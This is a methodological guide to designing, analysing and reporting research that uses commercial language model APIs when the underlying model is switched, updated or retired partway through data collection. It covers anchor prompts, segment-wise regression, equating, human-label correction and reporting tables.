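The anchors should stay the same throughout the study and go through the same code as the main calls, mixed in among them. A silent update leaves no time to compare the old and new deployments side by side, so the earlier anchor answers may be the only link between the two periods.

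### Planning an overlap period

A team that knows a switch is coming can run both deployments at once. Microsoft says that Azure customers can start testing the replacement about 90 days before a model retires on Global Standard, but only about 30 days before on provisioned deployments. On OpenAI's API, testing can start as soon as both models are available.

While the old and new deployments overlap, each block should run conditions A and B on both, in random order. Anchor prompts alone can show that the new model behaves differently, but not whether it changes the effect under study.

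Nagvekar warns that successive versions may not be available in the same region. If the team compared the old model in Sweden with the new one on Global Standard, both the model and the deployment type would differ. If possible, the team should also run the old model on Global Standard to compare the models on the same deployment type.

The number of calls depends on how precisely the team wants to measure a change in the effect. For a yes-or-no outcome with $n$ answers in each of the four combinations, the 95% margin of error is at most

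$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.25}{n}}$$

A margin of 10 percentage points requires 385 answers per combination. The same answers measure the average shift between deployments to within about 5 points. For the four-week study, the full plan is:

| Purpose | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Main study | 2 conditions × 400 answers | 800 |
| Anchors | 20 prompts × 2 answers × 20 days | 800 |
| Overlap | 2 conditions × 2 deployments × 385 answers | 1,540 |
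| Total | | 3,140 |

The anchors provide 400 answers in each half of the study, slightly more than the 354 needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%. The overlap is the most expensive part, and reducing its margin to 5 points would take over 6,100 calls. A team that plans to stop when the deployment is retired can leave out the overlap. The calculation treats every answer as independent. If the study has only a few scenarios, adding scenarios will usually be more informative than collecting more answers to each one.

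### Participants who return for several sessions

In a longitudinal study, each participant should stay on one deployment where possible, because a change of model between sessions is confounded with time in the study. Participants may also notice the change, and losing a familiar model could itself affect their mood or trust, as VentureBeat reported that users campaigned passionately to keep GPT-4o.

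The team can often avoid the problem by closing recruitment to the old deployment early enough. If each person takes part for eight weeks and the model retires on 15 May 2027, the last person should start by 20 March, or by 6 March if the team allows two weeks for missed sessions. Later recruits can use the new deployment from their first session, and the team can randomly assign people to conditions within each deployment group.

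If the provider retires the old model earlier than planned, some participants may still have sessions left. The team could hold those sessions early, as long as it shortens the interval equally in every condition. It could also end the main study at the last session on the old model and treat later sessions as a separate follow-up.

If everyone has to continue, the team can use the overlap period to measure the effect of the change by randomly choosing half the participants in each condition to move to the new model one session earlier than the rest. At that session, people at the same stage of the study are using different models, so the team can separate the effect of the model from the effect of time. The nutrition chatbot trial that replaced its model by week five had no such comparison.

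No participant's model should change during a conversation. If the chatbot relies on earlier sessions, the new deployment needs the same stored history. The team should decide in advance what to tell participants about the change, and give everyone who uses the model the same explanation.

### Rules to set before collection

Decisions made during an outage can bias a study, especially if the person making them has seen the results. Dunn and colleagues warn that researchers can keep rewriting prompts until they get the result they want. Deciding whether to pause or continue after a switch gives them similar freedom. The team should write its rules for these decisions into the study plan and name someone to apply them who does not see results by condition.

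The rules should cover every kind of switch, even one that leaves the answers looking the same. A suspected silent update needs its own rule because the evidence is statistical. The following rules would suit many studies:

| Event | Action | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns an unexpected model name | The script pauses all conditions | The named person approves any restart |
| Quota runs out | The script pauses all conditions and waits | No approval needed |
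| An outage lasts less than a day | The script waits and resumes the same queue | No approval needed |
| An outage lasts longer | All conditions move to a tested deployment of the same snapshot in another region | The named person |
| Two anchor tests in a row find a change | The team pauses and investigates | The named person approves any restart |
| Someone proposes using a mini model | All conditions stay paused unless the study plan allows it | The named person and the lead researcher |

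Switching to a mini model needs the strictest rule because it changes the model itself. If the plan allows this switch, the team should move every condition at the same time and log the start of a new segment. Moving to another region is less serious when the snapshot stays the same, but the team should still test the backup before the study begins.

Software companies often respond to a model change by editing their prompts until the old behaviour returns, and Chishti and colleagues list this among their remedies. In an experiment, however, the edited prompt may be a different treatment. If the team has to change the prompt, both conditions should restart together in a new segment.

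### Scoring answers as they arrive or at the end

When a model scores the texts in a study, it is usually better to save them and score them all at the end than to score each one as it arrives. One snapshot can then score every text in random order within a day or two, so a change of scorer during the main collection can't create a difference between conditions. Scoring at the end does not remove differences caused by a change in the model that wrote the texts.

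Scoring on arrival is necessary when the study uses the score immediately, for example to give students feedback. The team can then keep the live score as a record of what the student saw and use the final snapshot to produce a second score for analysis. Scoring a small pilot sample early also helps the team find faults in the instructions in time to fix them.

Saving the texts requires permission to store them until the end of the study. The provider may also retire the scorer the team tested at the beginning before then, so the team should check the final snapshot against human-coded texts. Dunn and colleagues recommend measuring how often a model gives the same output when it repeats a task, and how well it agrees with a model from another company.

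They also suggest asking whether the published analysis could run again without calling a language model. For simple tasks, such as counting words or checking a format, a language model can write a scoring program that other researchers can rerun after the model has been retired. In *Don't black box your research*, Alvarado and Hufton (2026), two editors of the journal *Patterns*, urge authors to make their work reproducible many years into the future and point them to this advice.

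For judgments that a simple program can't make, an open-weight scorer is often a good choice, even if the study itself uses GPT. The European Open Source AI Index notes that research is especially vulnerable when it relies on closed models as evaluators, because developers retire those models. A team that saves a copy of an open scorer can score a new condition two years later by the same standard as the old ones.

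## How should data from before and after a switch be analysed?

The safest analysis compares the conditions within each deployment first, then combines the results. If each deployment ran only one condition, this comparison is impossible, and the team needs either new data or a strong assumption about the effect of the switch.

### Dividing the data into segments

Once a team has dated the switch from its logs or anchor prompts, it can divide the data into segments, each collected under one constant deployment. If a script sent some requests to a mini model when the quota ran out, the team should sort answers by the returned model name rather than by date. If a model scored the texts, each text's segment depends on which version scored it.

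When the date of the switch is uncertain, the team can leave the doubtful days out of the main analysis. It can then rerun the analysis twice, once with those days in the earlier segment and once with them in the later one, to see whether the conclusion changes.

The next step is to count the answers for each condition in each segment. In this example, the outcome is the share of "yes" answers:

| Segment | Condition A | Condition B | Difference |
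|---|---|---|---|
| Old deployment | 90 of 300 (30%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 12 points |
| New deployment | 50 of 100 (50%) | 168 of 300 (56%) | 6 points |
| All data | 140 of 400 (35%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 17.5 points |

The difference in the last row is larger than on either deployment. It is too large, as in the earlier example of 35% against 45% refusals, because most of B's answers came from the deployment that produces "yes" more often.

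### Combining the segments

A team that wants one overall figure can average the differences from the segments and give more weight to those with more information. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* gives the weight for each segment as

$$w = \frac{1}{1/n_A + 1/n_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of answers in the two conditions. Both segments in the example have a weight of 75, so the combined difference is the plain average of 12 and 6, or 9 points. Its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 17.

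The weights also show how much the uneven split has reduced precision. They add up to 150, whereas 800 answers divided evenly would give 200. The study is therefore about as precise as a balanced one with 300 answers per condition instead of 400. A segment that contains only one condition has a weight of zero, however many answers it contains.

If researchers subtract the estimated shift between deployments from every answer on the new one, then analyse all 800 answers as if no switch had happened, their standard error will be about 13% too small. The estimated difference would still be 9 points, but the standard error would be calculated as if the data were balanced. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not fix this, because the size of the understatement depends on how unevenly the conditions are spread.

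The damage can be much greater in studies that run thousands of tests. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* reanalysed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. The laboratory had processed the samples on 17 chips, and several chips held only one of the main treatments. When the authors corrected the data for chip effects and then left the chip out of the statistical model, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between treatments, compared with 11 when they included the chip in the model.

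### The regression model

A regression can estimate all of this at once. Let $B$ be 1 for answers in condition B and 0 for condition A, and let $N$ be 1 for the new deployment and 0 for the old one. The model is

$$\text{expected outcome} = m + t\,B + d\,N + g\,(B \times N)$$

The letters have the same meanings as in the bias formula:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
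| $m$ | Condition A on the old deployment | 30% |
| $t$ | Effect of B on the old deployment | 12 points |
| $d$ | Change in condition A after the switch | 20 points |
| $g$ | Change in the effect of B after the switch | −6 points |

In this model, the coefficient $t$ is the effect of B on the old deployment, not its overall effect. The effect on the new deployment is $t + g$, or 6 points. If the team leaves out the interaction $g$, the coefficient for condition becomes the combined effect of 9 points. A study with three segments needs a second pair of $d$ and $g$ terms.

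For yes-or-no outcomes, many researchers use logistic regression, whose coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of the odds. Researchers can convert the results to percentages to show the size of the effect on each deployment.

The intervals here are also calculated as if every answer were independent. If the 800 answers come from 20 scenarios, the statistical model should account for scenario, because answers to the same scenario tend to be similar and the switch may affect answers to some scenarios more than others.

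### When is pooling defensible?

A combined effect is easiest to interpret when B has a similar effect on both deployments. Teams often test whether the interaction between B and deployment is statistically significant and pool the data if it is not. In a small study, a non-significant result is only weak evidence that the effects are similar.

The interaction in the example is −6 points, with a 95% interval from about −22 to 10. It isn't significant, but the effect on the new deployment could still be anywhere from about 22 points smaller to 10 points larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 6 points, the team would need about 2,100 answers in each of the four combinations, or more than 8,000 in total.

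Comparing the two segments' p-values is no better. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in model-coded data, notes that two effects may not differ significantly even when only one of them is significant. Here, the effect is 12 points on the old deployment (interval 1 to 23), which is significant, and 6 points on the new one (interval −5 to 17), which is not. That alone doesn't show that the treatment stopped working after the switch.

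A team learns more by deciding in advance how large an interaction would matter. If a change of 5 points would alter the conclusion, the team should describe the segments as similar only if the whole interval for $g$ lies between −5 and 5. In the example, the interval extends well outside this range.

Pooling also suits a claim about a product if each version's weight matches its share of use. The weights above reflect precision, so they may not match those shares. In other cases, the team should report the effect for each segment first and treat the combined figure as a summary.

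### Date terms and other covariates

Some analysts adjust for time by adding the date to the regression as a straight line. This suits a gradual change, but a switch happens all at once. Suppose condition A stays at 30% for ten days, then jumps to 50% for the next ten. The best-fitting straight line rises from 25% to 55%. At the switch, the line is at 40%, which is 10 points too high for the days just before and 10 points too low for the days just after. If most of condition B's answers come from the days just after the switch, it will look more effective than it is.

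Bofill Roig and colleagues compared a linear date term with a step term in simulated medical trials. The linear term gave too many false positives when the real trend was not a straight line. The step term kept the false positive rate at the planned level even when the trend was linear or rose and then fell, as long as the trend was the same in every treatment group and the trial assigned patients in blocks. If a model may also have drifted within a segment, a team can include both terms.

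Neither term helps when condition and deployment coincide completely. Suppose A scored 30% on the old deployment and B scored 55% on the new one. The columns $B$ and $N$ in the regression are then identical, and the data fit all of these explanations equally well:

| Effect of condition | Effect of deployment | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0 points | 25 points |
| 5 points | 20 points | 25 points |
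| −10 points | 35 points | 25 points |

Statistical software will usually drop one of the columns, sometimes with only a brief warning. If it drops the deployment column, the 25-point effect it reports for condition will be the sum of the condition and deployment effects.

Adjusting for answer length, response time or the number of reasoning tokens cannot solve this. The new model, the treatment or both may change these variables, so adjusting for them can remove part of the treatment effect and leave part of the difference caused by the model change. Centring each deployment's data on its own average is worse, because it sets both conditions' averages to zero and so removes the whole difference between them, including any treatment effect.

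### Repairing a fully confounded study

The most direct fix is to run the missing condition on the deployment that is still available. Suppose the scores of 30% and 55% came from 400 answers each. B appears to raise the score by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 18 to 32. The team then runs condition A on the new deployment 200 times and gets 50%.

| Condition | Old deployment | New deployment |
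|---|---|---|
| A | 30% of 400 | 50% of 200 |
| B | No data | 55% of 400 |

The like-for-like difference is 55% minus 50%, or 5 points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{200} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{400}} \approx 0.043$$

so the 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to 13.5 points. The new runs also show that the switch raised condition A by about 20 points, which accounts for most of the original difference. B may still have a modest effect, or none.

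Increasing the runs of A to 400 would reduce the interval's margin from 8.5 points to about 7. Further runs of A could not reduce it below about 5, because B would still have only 400 answers.

The team should therefore consider running B again as well, also because the new A answers may come weeks after the original B answers, and even a fixed snapshot can give different answers within days. Running 200 of each in shuffled blocks gives a fair comparison without any of the earlier data, though with a margin of error of nearly 10 points. If the new B answers are close to the old ones, the team has some reason to combine them.

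#### What stays unknown

If the provider has retired the old deployment, nobody can fill the empty cell in the table. The team can estimate the effect of B on the new deployment, but not on the old one. B might have scored 35% there, also a 5-point effect, or it might have scored 20% or 50%. A paper meant to make a claim about GPT-4o would have to make one about GPT-5.1, or whatever model came next, instead.

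If the old deployment is still running, the team should run B on it before the retirement date, ideally alongside some new runs of A. The team would then have data in all four cells and could estimate the interaction.

#### Studies with human participants

An extra 200 calls to a model may take minutes. But a study that measured how people responded to a chatbot needs new participants to repair the comparison, because the original control group has already had its first conversation.

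Recruiting only new control participants and comparing them with the earlier treatment group would replace one confound with another, because people who join in November may differ from those who joined in September. The team should instead randomly assign the new participants to both conditions on the new deployment, which amounts to repeating the experiment on a smaller scale.

If a model only scored the participants' work, the team can rescore the saved texts from both conditions with one snapshot, without recruiting new participants.

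### Linking through anchor prompts

When new runs are impossible, researchers may be able to estimate the shift from anchor prompts that ran on both deployments. The method resembles test equating, which exam boards use to compare scores from different versions of a test.

Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, describes two groups of students who take different versions of a 100-question test, with 20 questions in common. The first group averages 72% on version 1 and the second averages 77% on version 2. The second group may be stronger, or its test easier. On the common questions, the first group gets 65% and the second 75%, so the second group appears to be 10 points stronger. But it scored only 5 points higher overall, so version 2 was probably about 5 points harder.

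In a model study, the deployments correspond to the groups of students, the conditions to the test versions, and the anchor prompts to the common questions. If condition A scored 72% on the old deployment and condition B scored 77% on the new one, the raw difference would be +5 points. If the score on the anchor prompts also rose from 65% to 75%, subtracting that 10-point rise would give an estimated effect of −5 points for B.

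Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification and warns that a full equating method could lead to the opposite conclusion. The calculation assumes that the shift on the anchors equals the shift on the study's own prompts. The team can't check this assumption if each deployment ran only one condition.

#### When anchors mislead

Another of Kolen's examples shows how the assumption can fail. Two groups both average 75% on a test in which half the questions are type I and half are type II. The first group gets 70% on type I and 80% on type II, and the second group does the reverse. If three-quarters of the common questions are type I, the first group will score 72.5% on them and the second 77.5%, so the second group will look 5 points stronger although the groups are equal overall.

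Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 95 percentage points on prime numbers and rose by 29 on composite ones. A team that used composite numbers as anchors for a study of primes would have adjusted its results in the wrong direction.

Real exams have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* found that the common questions in a British medical exam were easier than the others. They were also somewhat harder for candidates from outside the UK, while the remaining questions were somewhat easier for them. The effect on the equating was unclear.

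Kolen recommends making the common questions, or anchors, a "mini version" of the whole test and using plenty of them. In a model study, the anchors should therefore have the same topics, format and answer length as the study prompts. A second set of anchors that links to a different earlier version can serve as a check on the first.

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) also lists the requirement that the link should be the same whichever subgroup provides the data. A team can partly test this by calculating the shift separately for each type of anchor prompt. If anchors about money shift by 3 points and anchors about crime shift by 20, no single correction will suit a study that covers both.

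A link that worked for one switch may also fail for the next. Laboratory scientists call a reference sample "commutable" if it responds to a change of measuring method as ordinary samples do. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs* that commutability is specific to a particular pair of methods. Similarly, anchors that tracked a study's prompts well from one GPT-4o snapshot to another might not do so from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1.

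#### Evidence from laboratories

Good anchors can work even when confounding is complete. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, tested seven ways to correct for differences between laboratory batches. They used cells from a father, a mother and one of their identical twin daughters, and arranged some of the data so that each batch contained only one person's cells.

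Centring each batch on its own average worked only when the people were evenly spread across batches. Dividing each measurement by the result for a reference sample in the same batch worked well whether the spread was even or uneven, for all three types of data. But the reference sample came from the other twin, so it closely resembled the samples under study. Anchor prompts will rarely match a study's own prompts that closely.

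Linking also adds uncertainty. Suppose that in the study with scores of 30% and 55%, the anchor score rose from 40% to 58%, with 400 answers on each deployment. Subtracting the 18-point rise from the 25-point difference gives an adjusted effect of 7 points, with an interval from about −2.5 to 16.5. That interval is wider than the one from the 200 new runs of A, and it doesn't account for any mismatch between the anchors and the study prompts. New runs of the missing condition are therefore better whenever the team can still get them.

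### Borrowing earlier control data

A study can also have a condition that starts after the switch while others run throughout. Suppose conditions A and C each produced 200 answers on the old deployment and 200 on the new one, and B ran only on the new one. The team can compare B with A's new answers alone, but it might also want to use A's 200 older answers.

Medical platform trials call these older data non-concurrent controls. In the method that Bofill Roig and colleagues analysed, the older treatment, which corresponds to C, provides an estimate of how much outcomes changed over time. The estimated control result on the new deployment is

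$$(1 - r)\,A_{new} + r\,\left[A_{old} + (C_{new} - C_{old})\right]$$

where $r$ is the weight of the older data. With equal numbers of answers from A and C on both deployments, $r$ is 0.25.

Suppose A rises from 30% to 50% after the switch, C rises from 35% to 45%, and B scores 55%. Comparing B with only the new A answers gives an effect of 5 points. With borrowing, the estimated control result is three-quarters of 50% plus a quarter of 40% (A's old 30% plus C's 10-point rise), or 47.5%, so the estimated effect of B is 7.5 points. The extra 2.5 points are bias, because C rose by 10 points less than A.

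Borrowing older controls therefore biases the estimate of B's effect when the conditions respond differently to the switch. In some of the simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues, this raised the false positive rate from the planned 2.5% to over 10%. A team can test whether A and C changed by the same amount, but will often have too little data to detect a difference that matters. Adding an interaction term that allows the changes to differ removes the bias, but the older controls then contribute nothing to the estimate.

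Acting on results during the study can also introduce bias. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) found that stopping an older treatment early because it looked ineffective could bias the estimate for the newer one, even when outcomes had not changed over time. A team could introduce the same bias by dropping condition C after disappointing results and then using its data to adjust the control data.

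*Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) describes Bayesian methods that borrow less from older controls when they differ more from newer ones. After a switch that moved condition A by 20 points, such a method should borrow very little from the data collected before the switch.

In the example, borrowing reduces the variance of the control estimate by 25%. Running A another 67 times on the new deployment would achieve the same reduction without assuming anything about C. When the subject is a model, new runs are nearly always better. Borrowing makes more sense when each observation is a person who is hard to recruit. Even then, Bofill Roig and colleagues recommend also reporting the comparison that uses only concurrent controls.

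### Correcting a model's coding with human-coded samples

If a model coded the texts and the team cannot rescore them all with one snapshot, people can code a random sample from each segment. For example, if the old model coded 1,000 texts from condition A for aggression and its replacement coded 1,000 from condition B, people could code 200 texts from each set.

| | A, old model | B, new model |
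|---|---|---|
| Aggressive according to the model | 40% of 1,000 | 48% of 1,000 |
| Sampled texts that only the model called aggressive | 20 of 200 | 34 of 200 |
| Sampled texts that only people called aggressive | 8 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Net overcount by the model | 6 points | 15 points |
| Corrected share | 34% | 33% |

After correction, the apparent 8-point difference becomes −1 point, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The correction works even though each condition was coded entirely by a different model, because the human coders apply the same standard to both. They should receive the texts from both segments in random order, without knowing which condition each text came from or which model coded it. If one group coded the first sample and a stricter group coded the second, the human standard would have changed as well.

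#### Design-based supervised learning

The calculation in the table is a simple version of methods that also work in regressions. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced design-based supervised learning, or DSL. It first trains a statistical model on the human-coded texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information. It then gives every text a corrected value:

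$$\tilde{y} = \hat{g} + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(y - \hat{g})$$

where $\hat{g}$ is the predicted human label, $y$ is the actual human label, $R$ is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 if not, and $\pi$ is the probability that the text entered the human-coded sample.

In the example, $\pi$ is 0.2. In a group of texts whose predicted value is 0.8, those outside the sample keep that value. A sampled text gets 1.8 if the human coder labels it "aggressive" and −3.2 if not. These values make no sense for a single text, but the average across the whole group is right. If half of the texts in the group are really aggressive, the corrected values average 0.5, even though the prediction was 0.8. The researcher then uses the corrected values as the outcome in the regression.

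The method doesn't require the language model to be accurate, but the team must know each text's probability $\pi$ of being selected for human coding, and that probability must be above zero. If people coded only texts from before the switch, later texts had no chance of selection and the guarantee fails. Each segment therefore needs its own random sample. Texts picked because they looked difficult would qualify only if the team had set their selection probabilities in advance.

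The correction is needed even when labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a coder was right 90% of the time, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a real dataset about misinformation, a language model was 78% accurate, and the uncorrected intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, DSL raised that figure to 96%.

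#### How many human labels?

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared DSL with prediction-powered inference, which estimates the result from the model's labels and then subtracts the error found in the human-coded sample. They used at least 200 expert labels because both methods became unstable with fewer. Their regressions had four explanatory variables, which is probably why they needed more labels than estimating a simple proportion would.

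DSL was more accurate on average, but on one of the four datasets it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the human labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. A team should therefore also report the estimate from the human labels alone. In the aggression example, that estimate would have a margin of about 9 points instead of 8, so the 2,000 model labels add only a little precision.

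Smaller samples can still reveal that a model used for coding has changed. *OLAF* (2025), a set of guidelines for software engineering research, suggests keeping 50 to 100 expert-coded items and rerunning the model on them after any change of version, prompt or settings. In an example from *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), agreement with human coders falls from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.58 after a model update, which passes the paper's check, and later to 0.53, which triggers a warning.

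Agreement alone doesn't show whether to correct the results up or down. The old model in the table agreed with people on 86% of the sampled texts and overcounted aggression by 6 points. If its false positives and false negatives had been swapped, it would still have agreed on 86% but would have undercounted by 6. *OLAF* also recommends comparing how often the model uses each label, which would help reveal such a change.

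#### When the human labels are imperfect

These methods treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL to projects in which ordinary coders label the sample and an expert settles only some of the cases. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, which then correct the model's. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the cases the expert settled. The expert must also review some texts on which the coders agree, since two coders can make the same mistake.

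*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method that needs no human labels. It combines at least three imperfect sets of labels, such as those from three language models, and uses the pattern of agreement between them to estimate how often each is wrong. The method assumes that the models' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and measured features of the text, such as its difficulty. Two GPT snapshots may well share mistakes that those features don't capture, so models from different companies are a better choice. When the data include a known switch, a human-coded sample is safer if the team can afford one.

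### How large a shift would overturn the result?

If a team can't run the missing condition, has no suitable anchors and can't code a sample by hand, it can still calculate how large the difference between the deployments would have to be to explain its result.

If the switch shifts both conditions by the same amount, the team can rearrange the bias formula to find how large a shift would account for the whole observed effect. They divide the effect by the difference between the conditions' shares of new-deployment data. A smaller shift would be enough to make the confidence interval include zero.

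In the table below, A scores 44% and B scores 56%, with 400 answers each. The observed effect is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

| How the data divide | Difference in shares | Shift that makes the interval reach zero | Shift that explains the whole effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A all old, B all new | 100% | 5 points | 12 points |
| Half of A old, B all new | 50% | 10 points | 24 points |
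| Mini model gave 5% of A's answers and 15% of B's | 10% | 51 points | 120 points |

The last result is very hard to overturn, since a percentage can't shift by 120 points and even a 51-point shift would be unusual. The first result is fragile. For the study with scores of 30% and 55%, the interval started at 18 points, so an 18-point shift would have been enough to cast doubt on the effect. The new runs of A showed a shift of about 20 points.

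The team then has to judge which shifts are plausible. Tests of the same two models on a similar task are the best guide. If there are none, using a range based on shifts seen in other upgrades is better than assuming no change. That range will be wide, because the GPT-4 upgrade in 2023 moved some outcomes by less than 5 points and others by more than 70. Choosing the range before calculating the result prevents the team from picking one that protects its conclusion.

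The team should also check the assumption that the switch shifts A and B equally. If the shifts may differ, the team should repeat the calculation with several values of the interaction, which is the difference between the two shifts. For example, if B's data all come from the new deployment and the switch raises B by 5 points more than A, the observed effect includes 5 points that are part of B's effect on the new deployment but not on the old one.

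The same calculation helps when a team suspects a silent update but can't confirm it. Suppose the team's anchor prompts had an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift, and the team detected none. That is reassuring for the study with the occasional fallback to a mini model, where only a shift of about 51 points would matter. It is much less reassuring for the study that ran A first and B later, where a 5-point shift would matter and the anchor prompts could easily have missed it.

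## What should a paper report about its deployments?

Readers can check how a team handled a switch between deployments only if the paper reports which deployment produced each answer and the team has kept the answers. Many published studies meet neither condition.

### Why published studies fail to reproduce

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 articles from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. The researchers managed to run five of the 18 studies and repeated each up to 30 times. They counted an original result as reproduced if it fell within the 95% range of their own results. None of the five studies reproduced fully, two reproduced partly, and three did not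 reproduce.

Retired models explain only a small part of this. Of the 13 studies that did not run, three relied on a retired model, and each of those also had another fault, such as errors in the code. The other ten failed for other reasons, including missing scripts and unlisted software versions. Of the 85 articles, 50 had published no code or data, or too little to use.

The role of model changes is harder to determine in the studies that did run. One paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, without saying which GPT-4. With the June 2023 snapshot, Angermeir and colleagues got a range of about 46% to 55%. That gap is too large for ordinary random variation, but a different snapshot or the software they had to rebuild could have caused it. A second paper named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its published code did not request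 that version. Angermeir and colleagues used a later snapshot, and 21 of the 26 results fell outside their range.

Five studies are too few to show which reporting habits help, but the articles they examined omitted basic details. Of the 85 articles, eight did not name their model and only 29 gave the temperature. Ten of the 18 code packages did not specify a dated model version. Even among articles with a badge for reusable code and data, about half no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

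### How soon the models disappear

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how long models outlast the papers that use them. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers from 2022 onwards and used GPT-4o to extract model names from the abstracts. Two people checked a sample of 50 and found the extraction 96.2% accurate on average. The researchers then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common models.

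One study counted each model in each paper as one mention and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 3,715 cases (41.6%), the model had been retired before publication or was due to be retired within two years of it. In 256 of those cases, the model was already retired at publication. A third of the papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

The 41.6% is already out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their dates, OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, so none of the roughly 1,430 mentions of those models counted towards it. Both are now due to leave OpenAI's API in January 2027, so every paper on them published since January 2025 will count. These two models alone could raise the share to as much as 58%. Wolfrath and colleagues also did their own extraction with a GPT-4o snapshot on Azure that Microsoft has retired on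 Standard deployments.

The figures come from abstracts, which often give the model only as "GPT-4", so the researchers had to apply one retirement date to all its versions. Retirement prevents anyone from rerunning a study on the same model, but it doesn't make the finding wrong.

Models can disappear much faster than this. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently models identify the structure of a prompt, collecting the main data between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When Sarkar tried to reach all fifteen models named in the study on 17 August, the host had withdrawn ten, including four of the eight in the main results. These were open models on one company's service, so the pace is weak evidence of how quickly GPT deployments disappear. Other researchers may also still find the weights elsewhere.

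### What current guidance asks for

Twenty-two researchers first issued the *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* in August 2025 and last revised them in June 2026. The guidelines separate what authors must report from what they should report. For behavioural science, Feuerriegel and colleagues publish a form called *GUIDE-LLM*. They started with 29 possible items and kept the 14 that more than two-thirds of an expert panel supported.

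Medicine has several reporting checklists. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* has 19 main items and 50 subitems. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum set for studies of how accurate models are in healthcare. The CHART statement, which is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, covers model identifiers and the archiving of responses, according to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*.

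In the opinion article *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) give the most relevant advice from the medical literature for a study that switched deployments. For commercial systems that the vendor updates continuously, they ask authors to report the exact dates of use and any changes the vendor announced during the study.

| What to report | Software engineering guidelines | *GUIDE-LLM* | Patil and colleagues |
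|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Required | Yes | Yes, as the vendor labels it |
| Date | Date the study ran | Date of access | Full date range |
| Settings | Required if the team set them; defaults recommended | Yes | Where available |
| Prompts | All of them | Exact text where possible | Prompt strategy |
| Access or hosting | Recommended; service tier required for timing studies | API, web or local | API or web interface |
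| Raw outputs | Interaction logs | Transcripts optional | Transcripts or a sample, where possible |
| A switch during the study | No separate item in the section on versions | No separate item | Changes the vendor announced |

All three recommend reporting the version, a date, the settings and some account of the prompts. None recommends reporting how many answers in each condition came from each model, which readers need to judge whether a switch biased the comparison. *GUIDE-LLM* requests separate entries when several models do different jobs, but it has no obvious place to report that two models did the same job in turn. The advice from Patil and colleagues would cover an announced upgrade, but not a silent update or a case where the team's own script fell back to a mini model.

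The software engineering guidelines include an example sentence for an Azure study that gives the version, temperature, token limit, seed, system fingerprint and a single date in January 2025. One date and one version work for data collected in one day, but would not be enough for a six-week study. The example also leaves out the region and deployment type. Its version is a preview, so the label does not guarantee fixed weights.

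Economists and political scientists have recently put more weight on repeated runs. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) argue that exact reproduction through a commercial API is generally impossible. They propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages (the code and data published with a paper), with guidance for the editors who check them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) reach a similar view in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, and count a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results. A paper therefore needs to report how much its results varied between runs, so that a later team that gets a different number can tell whether the difference is unusual.

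### A table with one row per segment

A short table can supply what the checklists leave out. The table below covers the earlier example of 800 answers, in which most of condition A ran before the switch and most of condition B ran after it. The dates, response times and failures are invented.

| Segment | Dates (2026) | Snapshot | Variant | Region | Deployment type | Settings | Answers, A / B | Median latency, A / B | Failures, A / B |
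|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 Feb to 12 Mar | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Full-size | swedencentral | Standard | Default temperature; 500-token limit | 300 / 100 | 2.1 s / 2.4 s | 3 / 1 |
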